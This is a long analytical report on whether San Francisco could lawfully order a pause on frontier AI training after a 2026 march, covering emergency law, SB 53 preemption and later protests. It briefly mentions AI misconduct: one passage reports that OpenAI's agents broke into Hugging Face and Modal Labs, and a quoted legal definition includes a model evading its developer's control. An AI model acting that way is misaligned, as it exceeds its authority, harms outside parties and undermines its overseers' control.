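Mayor Joseph Alioto stretched this power in August 1975, when he declared an emergency during a police strike and personally approved a pay rise of 13.05 percent. The plaintiff in *Verreos v. City and County of San Francisco* argued that only the supervisors could set police pay and that no public emergency had existed. The courts let the raise stand. A mayor could not repeat this today over the Board's objections, but the case shows that "welfare" can cover more than fires and floods. Opponents would first challenge an AI emergency on similar grounds.

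A bigger difficulty is how long a pause would have to last. The Board must review a local emergency at least every 60 days and end it at "the earliest possible date that conditions warrant". A one-year pause would need at least six reviews, and at each one the supervisors would have to explain why the peril continued. They would soon need to say what has to happen before companies can resume training, which the marchers have not done.

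### What the mayor could order

During a local emergency, section 8634 of the California Government Code lets the city issue orders "necessary to provide for the protection of life and property", such as a curfew. The city's Administrative Code has a looser test, allowing rules "reasonably related" to protecting life and property.

A pause on AI training is clearly related to the danger the marchers fear, but OpenAI and Anthropic could argue in court that an order covering only San Francisco isn't necessary, because the danger would remain while their rivals kept training. The city could reply that a partial measure can still reduce a risk, as a local campfire ban does even if the next county allows campfires. But rivals could catch up quickly, which would weaken that reply.

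An order would also have to be much more precise than "full pacing". It would need to define a frontier model, distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, and specify whether researchers could continue small experiments. Disobeying a lawful emergency order is a crime, and courts do not let a city punish people for breaking a rule too vague to understand.

The criminal penalty is small for companies of this size. The maximum under state law is a $1,000 fine, six months in jail, or both. Jail might worry individual managers, but to stop a determined company, the city would probably ask a judge for an injunction. The judge would first consider whether the order was legal.

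The Administrative Code also lets the mayor commandeer supplies and equipment for public use in an emergency, at fair value. That power is meant for obtaining things the city needs but lacks, such as medicine or generators. Seizing computers to keep them switched off would fit that purpose poorly.

### The state law that bars local rules

Even a perfectly drafted order would still have to contend with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which Scott Wiener wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report safety concerns.

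The act also limits what cities can do. According to the California Legislature's official summary at the head of the act, it preempts, or overrides, any "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" that a city or county adopts on or after 1 January 2025 if the measure is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns "their management of catastrophic risk".

The marchers' order would fit almost every word of this. San Francisco would have adopted it in 2026, and section 8634 describes emergency measures as "orders and regulations". OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It includes the dangers the marchers had in mind: incidents in which a model helps somebody make a biological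 weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

The clause was deliberate. A California Legislature analysis lists "Preemption of local regulation of frontier models" among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies usually prefer one set of state rules to a different set in each city. There is a reasonable case for statewide rules, since few cities employ anyone who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

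The city might try to avoid the clause by giving other reasons for a pause, such as lost jobs or rising rents, but these would not easily qualify as extreme peril under the emergency law. To justify an emergency, the city would have to show that AI could cause a catastrophe, and stronger evidence of that would make it clearer that SB 53 bars the order.

The marchers' lawyers would have one serious argument left, that SB 53 does not displace a city's emergency order because the city makes it on the state's behalf and it is not really a local rule. A city that issues emergency orders uses a power the state gave it. Deukmejian and Roche described emergencies as a matter of statewide concern and wrote that a county that declares one "acts for the state".

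The argument would probably fail. When two laws conflict, judges usually prefer the newer and more specific one, and SB 53 is newer than the emergency law and deals specifically with frontier AI. According to the summary, SB 53 also makes no exception for emergencies. And if frontier AI is a statewide concern, that favors leaving the decision to the state.

California had meanwhile chosen a different policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as a start on transparency and on gathering evidence for future regulation "without freezing a technology" that many people consider valuable. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that reporting allows government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, and that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers. It expected to learn more before regulating further, and it reserved that decision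 for itself.

### Federal law and the Constitution

Federal law was a less immediate obstacle. In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote that SB 53 could become a model for other states unless the federal government preempted such rules. Trump tried to discourage state rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the national framework that Campbell reported on followed in March.

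However, a president cannot cancel state or local laws by executive order, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI safety rules. San Francisco's order would therefore not have conflicted with any federal statute on frontier training. It would still have been an obvious target for the task force, since it would have stopped two leading American developers while the president was promising to beat China.

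The companies could also raise several constitutional objections:

- **Interstate commerce.** A court can strike down a local rule whose burden on trade between the states clearly exceeds its local benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic serve customers across the country, and the benefit to San Francisco would be doubtful if rivals kept training. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers in other states, so this objection would not automatically succeed.
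- **Property.** Government must pay compensation when it takes private property, and a rule that destroys the value of property can count as taking it. A temporary halt is easier to defend. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.
- **Free speech.** Courts have sometimes treated computer code as a form of expression, and a company could argue that training a language model deserves similar protection. Whether it does is unsettled.

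These objections are all weaker than SB 53's bar on local rules. They would matter more if the state removed that bar, and they would also apply to a pause ordered by California.

### The computers are elsewhere

San Francisco can enforce its rules only within city limits, and companies mostly train frontier models in huge data centres far outside the city. OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic has used an Amazon complex near New Carlisle, Indiana.

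The city could still try to restrict the work of researchers in San Francisco, who design the training runs, start them remotely and fix them when they go wrong. An order could forbid this work in offices in the city, which would be disruptive because large teams work better when they can meet.

An emergency declaration would not stop a company for long. An engineer who lives in Oakland could do much of the same work from home, and both companies have offices in other cities. If they moved their research teams permanently, San Francisco would lose tax revenue and whatever influence it has over them. Some residents might welcome lower rents, but the training would continue, which would be a defeat for the marchers.

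Plans for a data centre on the San Francisco waterfront were public at the time of the march. Three days later, Redmond (2026), in *AI operators aren't slowing down*, predicted that it would be unpopular in Dogpatch, the neighbourhood next to the site. The city has far more control over a building like that, because it would need the city's permission, but blocking it would not affect training in Texas or Indiana.

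### What earlier emergencies did

Some emergency declarations by San Francisco's leaders gave the city new legal powers, while others were political statements.

| Declaration | Who made it | Legal force | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, April 2019 | Board of Supervisors, by resolution | None over private companies | Stated that a climate emergency existed and asked for plans to cut emissions |
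| COVID-19, February 2020 | Mayor London Breed, with the Board's agreement | Yes | Allowed binding orders, including limits on evictions |
| Tenderloin, December 2021 | Breed, with the Board's agreement | Yes, for about 90 days | Let the city skip some of its own rules to help drug users faster |
| Rents, September 2026 | Mayor Daniel Lurie, in a speech | No formal proclamation known | Drew attention to measures for tenants |

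The pandemic is the best precedent for stopping private business. San Francisco's Budget and Legislative Analyst (2020) reported in *Board of Supervisors Role in Emergency Response* that the mayor had imposed an eviction moratorium through supplements to her emergency proclamation. The Board could approve or reject each order, and by June 2020 it had approved them all. Landlords lost an important legal right for months, so emergency orders can place heavy burdens on people who have done nothing wrong.

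The city's health officer issued the order that closed most offices in March 2020, using separate powers under state law. Those powers cover infectious diseases, toxins and similar threats to health, so they would not apply to AI. The virus was also already spreading in the Bay Area, and officials could count the patients.

The eviction orders also depended on help from the state. California law limits what cities can do about evictions, and in March 2020 Newsom suspended any state law that would have prevented them from acting. He could do so because he had proclaimed a statewide emergency. San Francisco would need similar help to get past SB 53, because a mayor cannot suspend a state law by himself.

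The Tenderloin emergency is closer to AI in one respect, because drug overdoses had been killing people there for years. The Board approved the declaration eight to two, although critics doubted that a long-standing problem was an emergency. Breed used it to open a centre for drug users without the usual delays over zoning and contracts. Relaxing the city's own rules is a much smaller step than ordering a company to stop its main work. The companies that lost the chance to bid for a contract also had little reason to sue.

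The climate resolution had no such effects, and the supervisors did not use it to close a power station or take cars off the road. Like the marchers' demand, it concerned a worldwide danger that the city cannot remove alone. Mandelman, whom Kaufmyn hoped to persuade about AI, had sponsored it, so her choice was sensible. If he responded to AI in the same way, she would get a resolution but no ban.

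Lurie declared a "rent emergency" a week before the march. *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom* (Gilman, 2026) reports that he spoke at Alamo Square Park and presented measures to help tenants keep their homes. More than two-thirds of San Franciscans rent. A formal local emergency would normally have triggered the state's law against price gouging, which limits most rent increases to 10 percent for the first 30 days. Nothing suggests that Lurie meant to trigger that law.

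His speech may still have made the marchers' request sound less strange. If the mayor could declare an emergency over one effect of the AI boom, they could reasonably ask him to declare one over what they considered a far worse effect. But the comparison supports only a declaration, and enforcing a pause would have required powers like those used in 2020.

### City Hall's response

Neither Lurie nor the City Attorney is known to have answered the marchers publicly, and no supervisor is known to have introduced an emergency declaration on AI. The City Attorney's silence reveals little, because that office usually gives the mayor and the Board legal advice in confidence.

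The others also had good political reasons to keep quiet. About two dozen people had marched, and refusing them openly would have drawn more attention to the request. Agreeing would have meant fighting two major employers, and the city would probably have lost. Gazetteer SF reported that Stop AI had also struggled to gain support in San Francisco, despite growing public anger about data centres and the risks of AI.

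One supervisor, Connie Chan, did respond to that anger. On 19 September, two days after the march, she wrote that "San Franciscans do not want a massive new data center in our city" and asked Wiener, her opponent in that autumn's race for Congress, whether he agreed. Her statement concerned a building in one neighbourhood, which voters can picture and the city can refuse, rather than the training runs the marchers were asking about, which nobody in San Francisco can see.

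Redmond, who shares much of the anger, argued instead that the only way to slow AI was to cancel the companies' share offerings. The city has no power over those either, since federal regulators oversee share sales.

### What the city could do instead

The easiest step would be for the Board to pass a resolution declaring that it considers frontier AI an emergency, supporting the marchers' conditional pause and asking Congress and California to act. SB 53 would not prevent a resolution that only expresses an opinion, because such a resolution does not regulate anyone. It would not force the companies to stop development, but they would find a statement from their home city harder to ignore than one from elsewhere.

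A hearing might be more useful. Supervisors could invite Amodei and Altman to explain in public what would make them stop, and ask independent experts whether their answers were adequate. The executives could decline, but that would hurt their reputations somewhat. The Board could also ask its Budget and Legislative Analyst for a report on the city's options, as it did during the pandemic.

The city could also prepare for an attack. The mayor chairs its Disaster Council, which includes three supervisors and develops the city's emergency plan. When the Budget and Legislative Analyst examined that plan in 2020, it had last been revised in May 2017. A plan for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, water and public transport would be useful even if the marchers were wrong about extinction. It would also give officials a clearer idea of when they should proclaim an emergency.

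San Francisco can set rules for its own use of AI. In late 2024 the Board passed an ordinance from Supervisor Hillary Ronen that requires city departments to disclose how they use AI, and she found its passage "surprisingly easy", according to Gazetteer SF's *No one really knows how San Francisco’s government is using AI*. The Board could also have the city prefer suppliers that promise a conditional pause. Courts generally give a government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, although a purchasing rule designed to punish particular companies would invite a lawsuit. The city's business is also too small to change the plans of a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

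The city has stronger powers over zoning, but they cover only the use of buildings and land. Under the charter, the Planning Commission can propose zoning rules and the Board can adopt them. A general limit on large data centres, based on noise, electricity or water, would probably not fall under SB 53, because it would apply to every owner and would not concern catastrophic risk. A ban aimed only at frontier developers would be much harder to defend.

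State law is the most promising route to an actual pause. Legislators could repeal the clause that stops cities from acting, or write a statewide pause themselves. The September appeal for a pacing agreement shows that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, already favoured a slowdown, though his office presented the appeal as no substitute for state action. A California law could also cover Google and Meta, which are headquartered in the state, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to stop while their nearest rivals continued.

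The city's Administrative Code also expressly allows the mayor to ask the Governor to proclaim a state of emergency. SB 53's bar on local governments does not apply to the Governor. In a state of emergency, he could issue orders himself or suspend the bar so that San Francisco could act, as he suspended limits on local eviction rules in 2020. He would still have to show that extreme peril existed in California, and any order would face the same constitutional objections. Newsom was unlikely to do either, having vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

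## What the march and the protests around it changed

The march of 17 September did not win an emergency declaration from San Francisco or a promise to pause from OpenAI or Anthropic. It may still have had slower effects, by drawing people into later protests or by changing what executives and voters thought. San Francisco had three more AI protests in the next nine weeks, two of them much larger, but little evidence connects them to the September march.

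### The walkout of 20 October

On Tuesday 20 October, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office and demanded a freeze on AI development to give the public and Congress time to set rules. They were part of a national walkout with rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The nonprofit Irreplaceable organised the walkout. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched the group in August.

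Stop the AI Race took part but did not lead. One of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke outside OpenAI, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the group among 22 partners. The others include National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Most of them are far bigger than Stop the AI Race and campaign mainly on other issues.

The demand was also broader than Trazzi's. Some signs in San Francisco were about data centres' water use, and others were about the power of technology companies. Irreplaceable sought action from Congress, which, unlike San Francisco, has authority over the whole country.

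The number of people who walked out nationally is unknown. Fifty rallies the size of San Francisco's would have drawn about 1,200 people, but rallies in New York or on a large campus may have been much bigger.

### The treaty march of 14 November

Stop the AI Race held its own next march on the afternoon of Saturday 14 November. More than 100 people gathered outside OpenAI and walked two miles across the city to ask Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to a treaty on AI at their coming meeting in China. Middlebrook (2026), in *Protest calls for AI treaty*, describes a hired brass band and a large papier-mâché handshake, with one hand painted as the American flag and the other as the Chinese flag. The group organised similar marches in other cities, and members of PauseAI and Stop AI joined the one in San Francisco.

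Trazzi's group had asked a mayor for an order that would bind only companies in his city. Two months later, it was again making a demand that also covered their rivals elsewhere. Thomas White, a volunteer, said the group wanted society to "pace the frontier of AI development" through a broad international treaty. "Pace" was the executives' word, while the earlier marches had used "pause".

The speakers wanted different things. Gregory John Ward, who coordinates PauseAI in the Bay Area, said his organisation would leave existing models alone, but he personally thought companies should withdraw some of them. Mark Schlosberg of Food and Water Watch, an environmental group, called for a halt to data centre construction. Trump and Xi met five days after the march and did not agree on a treaty.

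### The arrests of 19 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record. That day a crowd protested outside the Howard Street office where Reichstadter had sat alone 14 months earlier.

Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to 'please stop'* (2026) estimated a crowd of about 150, a third of them journalists, which leaves about 100 protesters. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) counted more than 100.

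Two groups had called people there separately. Stop AI wanted the government to halt the share offering and shut down Anthropic's work on superintelligence. Trading had already begun when its supporters met at 11am. Ban RSI wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Its organisers were Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation the Nightingale Collective, and Lauren Mangla of the AI Futures Project. Its speakers included the former insiders Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon. Coxon told the crowd he was optimistic about the future if the companies agreed to slow down and accept strict rules.

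Around noon dozens of people sat or stood in the office doorway, and private security guards could not persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that by 2:30pm police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the doors. Reichstadter was one of them. A police lieutenant told Pho that officers would give the four a ticket and a court date, then release them. The police department did not confirm the charges that day.

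In New York, police arrested at least four more people who tried to block the entrance to Nasdaq's building in Times Square. Their main complaint was about financial risk and had little to do with superintelligence. Stop Funding Billionaires, a group involved in that protest, feared that pension funds would buy Anthropic's shares and that teachers and firefighters would lose money if the AI boom collapsed (Wilkins 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*).

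None of this visibly hurt the offering. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price.

### Turnout over the year

San Francisco's protests against AI companies in 2026 each drew between about two dozen and a few hundred people. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described the earliest in the table below, a hurried protest in the first week of March against OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

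| Protest | Day | Occasion or demand | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March, OpenAI | Tuesday | OpenAI's military contract | About three dozen (Platformer) |
| 21 March, three companies | Saturday | Conditional pause | "Dozens" at the first stop (Campbell) |
| 11 July, three companies | Saturday | Conditional pause | "Hundreds" (Hunter); "low hundreds" (Sloan) |
| 17 September, OpenAI to City Hall | Thursday | AI emergency and a pause in the city | About two dozen (Torrez) |
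| 20 October, OpenAI | Tuesday | National freeze on AI | About two dozen (KQED) |
| 14 November, from OpenAI | Saturday | Treaty with China | More than 100 (Middlebrook) |
| 19 November, Anthropic | Thursday | Share offering; ban on recursive self-improvement | About 100, without journalists (Gazetteer SF) |

The difference between two dozen and more than 100 people is too large to be a counting error, even though these figures are estimates by reporters and participants, and people come and go during a march.

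The two obvious causes of the small crowd in September were the weekday morning and only two days' public notice. The October walkout, held on a Tuesday, had a national campaign and 22 partner organisations behind it and still drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco, so short notice alone probably doesn't explain the low turnout in September.

The 19 November protest shows that people will come on a weekday if the occasion is good enough. It was on a Thursday, and Stop AI had alerted the press only the day before. But the largest share offering in history was taking place that morning, well-known former employees were speaking, and the rally began at 11am instead of 9am. Dreamforce was a weaker occasion because it was another company's conference and its visitors could not grant the marchers' demand.

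The September demand may also have put some supporters off. It required them to believe that a city government could and should stop two of its largest employers, whereas in July they could ask executives for a promise that would bind a company only if its rivals made it too. No one surveyed the people who stayed at home, so this is a guess.

The September march doesn't seem to have made the later ones bigger. AI safety was national news that autumn, yet Stop the AI Race's November crowd was probably no larger than its July one. The group was organising marches in other cities by then, so it may have been growing elsewhere.

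### Did the protesters change the executives' minds?

Amodei's appeal for a slowdown came five days before the September march and helped to prompt it, so the march cannot have caused the appeal. If protests contributed to the executives' change of tone, they must have been the hunger strikes and the earlier marches.

The organisers' favourite example of effective pressure is Hassabis's answer at Davos about a conditional pause. Stop The AI Race concluded from it that "public pressure works." In July, Trazzi said more generally that chief executives were listening.

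New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis's reply to Emily Chang at length. He said "I think so", and that he had long dreamed of an international research centre, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, for the final steps to AGI. He added that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

He had given the same condition when explaining why he refused to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought then that a pause without China would achieve nothing and might make things worse. The hunger strikers may have made him more willing to say yes to a hypothetical question, but his main condition had not changed.

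The writer Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, thought the answer was "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. At the same meeting, Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

The protesters could have influenced Chang's question rather than the answer. Her wording was close to the strikers' demand, and a journalist who had read about them might well have used it. She is not known to have said where she got the idea.

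A coincidence in July could even more easily be mistaken for an effect of the protests. Three days after the march to Google DeepMind's office, Hassabis published a plan for an American standards body that would test new models for 30 days before release. According to Semafor, the leading laboratories could slow down together if the body found serious risks.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had spent months discussing his watchdog plan with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. He cited AI's growing use in cyberattacks as a "warning shot". The march could not have caused the plan, which was already under discussion, though earlier protests might have encouraged him to make it public.

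Other events explain the executives' change of tone at least as well:

- **Dangerous capabilities and incidents.** In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Axios, a second company, Modal Labs.
- **Automation of research.** On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code.
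- **Employees.** Amodei signed the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" petition, The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to write it. Coxon's resignation came four days before Amodei's essay.
- **Legislators.** Wiener, Bores and their colleagues had asked the companies to agree on a slowdown nine days before the essay.

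Amodei named technical progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. His account doesn't rule out the protesters' influence, since an executive might not want to admit that they had persuaded him, but the events he named are enough to explain the essay.

The protests could have had an effect by influencing employees. The London hunger strikers say some DeepMind staff supported them internally, and each march in San Francisco included appeals to people working in the buildings. If employees signed the petition because of a protest outside, the marchers would deserve part of the credit for what followed. Still, the petition did not include the marchers' demand for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted governments to build the means to slow development if necessary.

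Trazzi could make his claim more convincing by publishing the private evidence he says he has about OpenAI. Statements from employees who changed their minds after a protest would also help, especially if they described a decision that changed as a result. During the hunger strike, a sceptic asked him for predictions they could check later. He answered that he was fairly confident the strike would do more good than harm, which is too vague to check. He later offered his 22-minute documentary about the strike as the best follow-up, but a film by one of the participants is a poor test of his prediction.

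A comparison of three companies also suggests that the protests did not have a large effect. At the end of February, hundreds of people marched past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. By September the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI favoured some kind of slowdown, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not joined them. Protest may help most where an executive is already worried. DeepMind and OpenAI also faced more protests than Meta did, so the comparison is only suggestive.

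### What the public thought

Before the marches began, most Americans already wanted slower AI development. *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development down. In December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, in *Fox News Poll*).

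Opinion did not clearly change during 2026 either. In February, a month before Trazzi's first march, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A May poll put the figure at 71 percent (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In September it was 64 percent, while 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

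The polls used different questions, so small differences between them mean little. In February, for example, 16 percent answered "not sure". Among people who gave an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly", compared with about 65 percent in September. The figures give no sign of the rise in worry that a successful campaign would produce, but they don't show that worry fell either.

On other questions, Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the greatest change among young adults. The survey covered topics such as how businesses use AI and whether it performs tasks better than people. Protests in a few cities probably did not cause this national change, since many more people encounter AI at work or in school than encounter a protest.

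The public's priorities in the September poll are somewhat encouraging for the marchers. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar support for protecting workers. Fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which was Trump's main argument against slowing down. But people who think AI is moving too fast may want only testing or job protection, and the poll had no question about halting training, either in San Francisco alone or more widely.

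### The data centre votes

On 3 November, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The AI industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

At the treaty march eleven days later, Schlosberg took the results as a rejection of AI itself. He told the crowd, "People do not want AI", and said that candidates for governor had won after promising to suspend data centre construction. The results are consistent with an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 49 percent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 percent supported one.

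Opponents of the data centres mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A resident could vote against a noisy data centre next door and still use ChatGPT every day. The campaigns against data centres also started independently of Stop the AI Race. In February, before the group had held a march, 200 people protested against data centres at Virginia's state capitol. That was several times as many as came to the September march.

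The votes may slow frontier development slightly by making computing power harder and more expensive to obtain. But companies can build elsewhere, and none of the measures stops them from training models. The more useful lesson for the marchers may be that people oppose AI most effectively when they can vote on something specific that their local government controls. San Franciscans could vote on the proposed waterfront data centre but not on a training run in Texas.

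### What research on protest suggests

Political scientists have tried to work out whether protests cause the changes that follow them. This is difficult because large protests tend to happen where a cause is already popular, so a later change in votes or laws may have little to do with the protest.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to estimate the effects of the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away from some rallies but was unlikely to affect local politics in any other way, so it worked almost like a random experiment. Places with dry weather had larger rallies, and later a stronger movement and more Republican votes. Each extra protester produced well over one extra vote in the 2010 elections. The rallies seem to have mattered mostly because they recruited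 local organisers who kept working afterwards.

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. He also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and found they probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans.

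Both studies concern mass movements with local branches nationwide, and neither shows what two dozen people can achieve. They suggest that Trazzi should judge a march partly by how many participants organise something afterwards. By that measure, the September march appears to have done poorly, while the July march, which had 13 partner groups, may have done better.

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave showed elected officials in Belgium television reports about a protest and varied the details. Crowd size and agreement among the protesters had the greatest effect on the officials' opinions. The September march had one clear demand but a tiny crowd. November's treaty march was larger, but its speakers disagreed about whether to pause new models, withdraw old ones or stop data centres.

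Blocking a doorway is a different tactic, and the evidence on it is mixed. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people supported a movement less after reading that its members had blocked a road or damaged property. Stop AI could lose support this way, but other groups may gain it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. When one group used radical tactics, participants saw a more moderate group in the same movement as less radical and supported it more.

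A British study found something similar outside the laboratory. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of the same people before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group of people who had not heard of the disruption, so the researchers could not be sure that it caused the change.

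If this applies to AI, the arrests outside Anthropic might make Trazzi's peaceful marches look reasonable. But that would only work if people knew the groups were different, and a television viewer could easily blame Stop the AI Race for what Stop AI did.

### A constituency, or proof of how small it is

The optimistic case is that public protests give people who already think AI is developing too fast a way to act, and let them see that others agree. About two thirds of Americans hold this view, but almost none of them have ever protested about it. When Sloan walked past the baseball stadium in July, he thought most of the fans inside would agree more with the marchers than with the AI companies.

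New movements often start with a few dozen people. In March, Platformer's reporter watched strangers exchange contact details outside OpenAI and called them "maybe the first draft" of a movement. By November, the campaign had formed an alliance with national unions and environmental groups, several former employees of the companies had joined, and there had been marches in other cities on the same day. A nurses' union can bring members, money and lobbying experience that AI safety researchers lack.

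The pessimistic view is that a small march can do harm, because it shows politicians how few people will turn out when before they could only guess. Only about two dozen people came, even though nearly everything that autumn favoured the organisers. The head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, a researcher's resignation had been in the news for a week, and most of the country agreed that AI was moving too fast. An official at City Hall could reasonably conclude that AI safety would decide very few votes in San Francisco.

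Some protesters also kept coming back. David Krueger of Evitable spoke at the protest in early March, at the march on 21 March and outside Anthropic in November. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who had joined Reichstadter there in 2025, was in the doorway on the day of the share offering. Their persistence is admirable, but a movement needs new people to grow. The companies also have far more money. By March, political groups that support the AI industry had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as those that favour regulation.

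The pessimists are right that the September march had no visible effect on the city or the companies, but they are less convincing about the whole series of protests. The turnout on 11 July and 19 November shows that San Francisco has at least a hundred people, and probably several hundred, who will protest about advanced AI when the time and occasion suit them. That is enough to keep a campaign going and to question executives, but far too few to worry a mayor. The alliance with unions and opponents of data centres could supply the numbers if its members also wanted a pause in training, but most of them joined to protect jobs or water.
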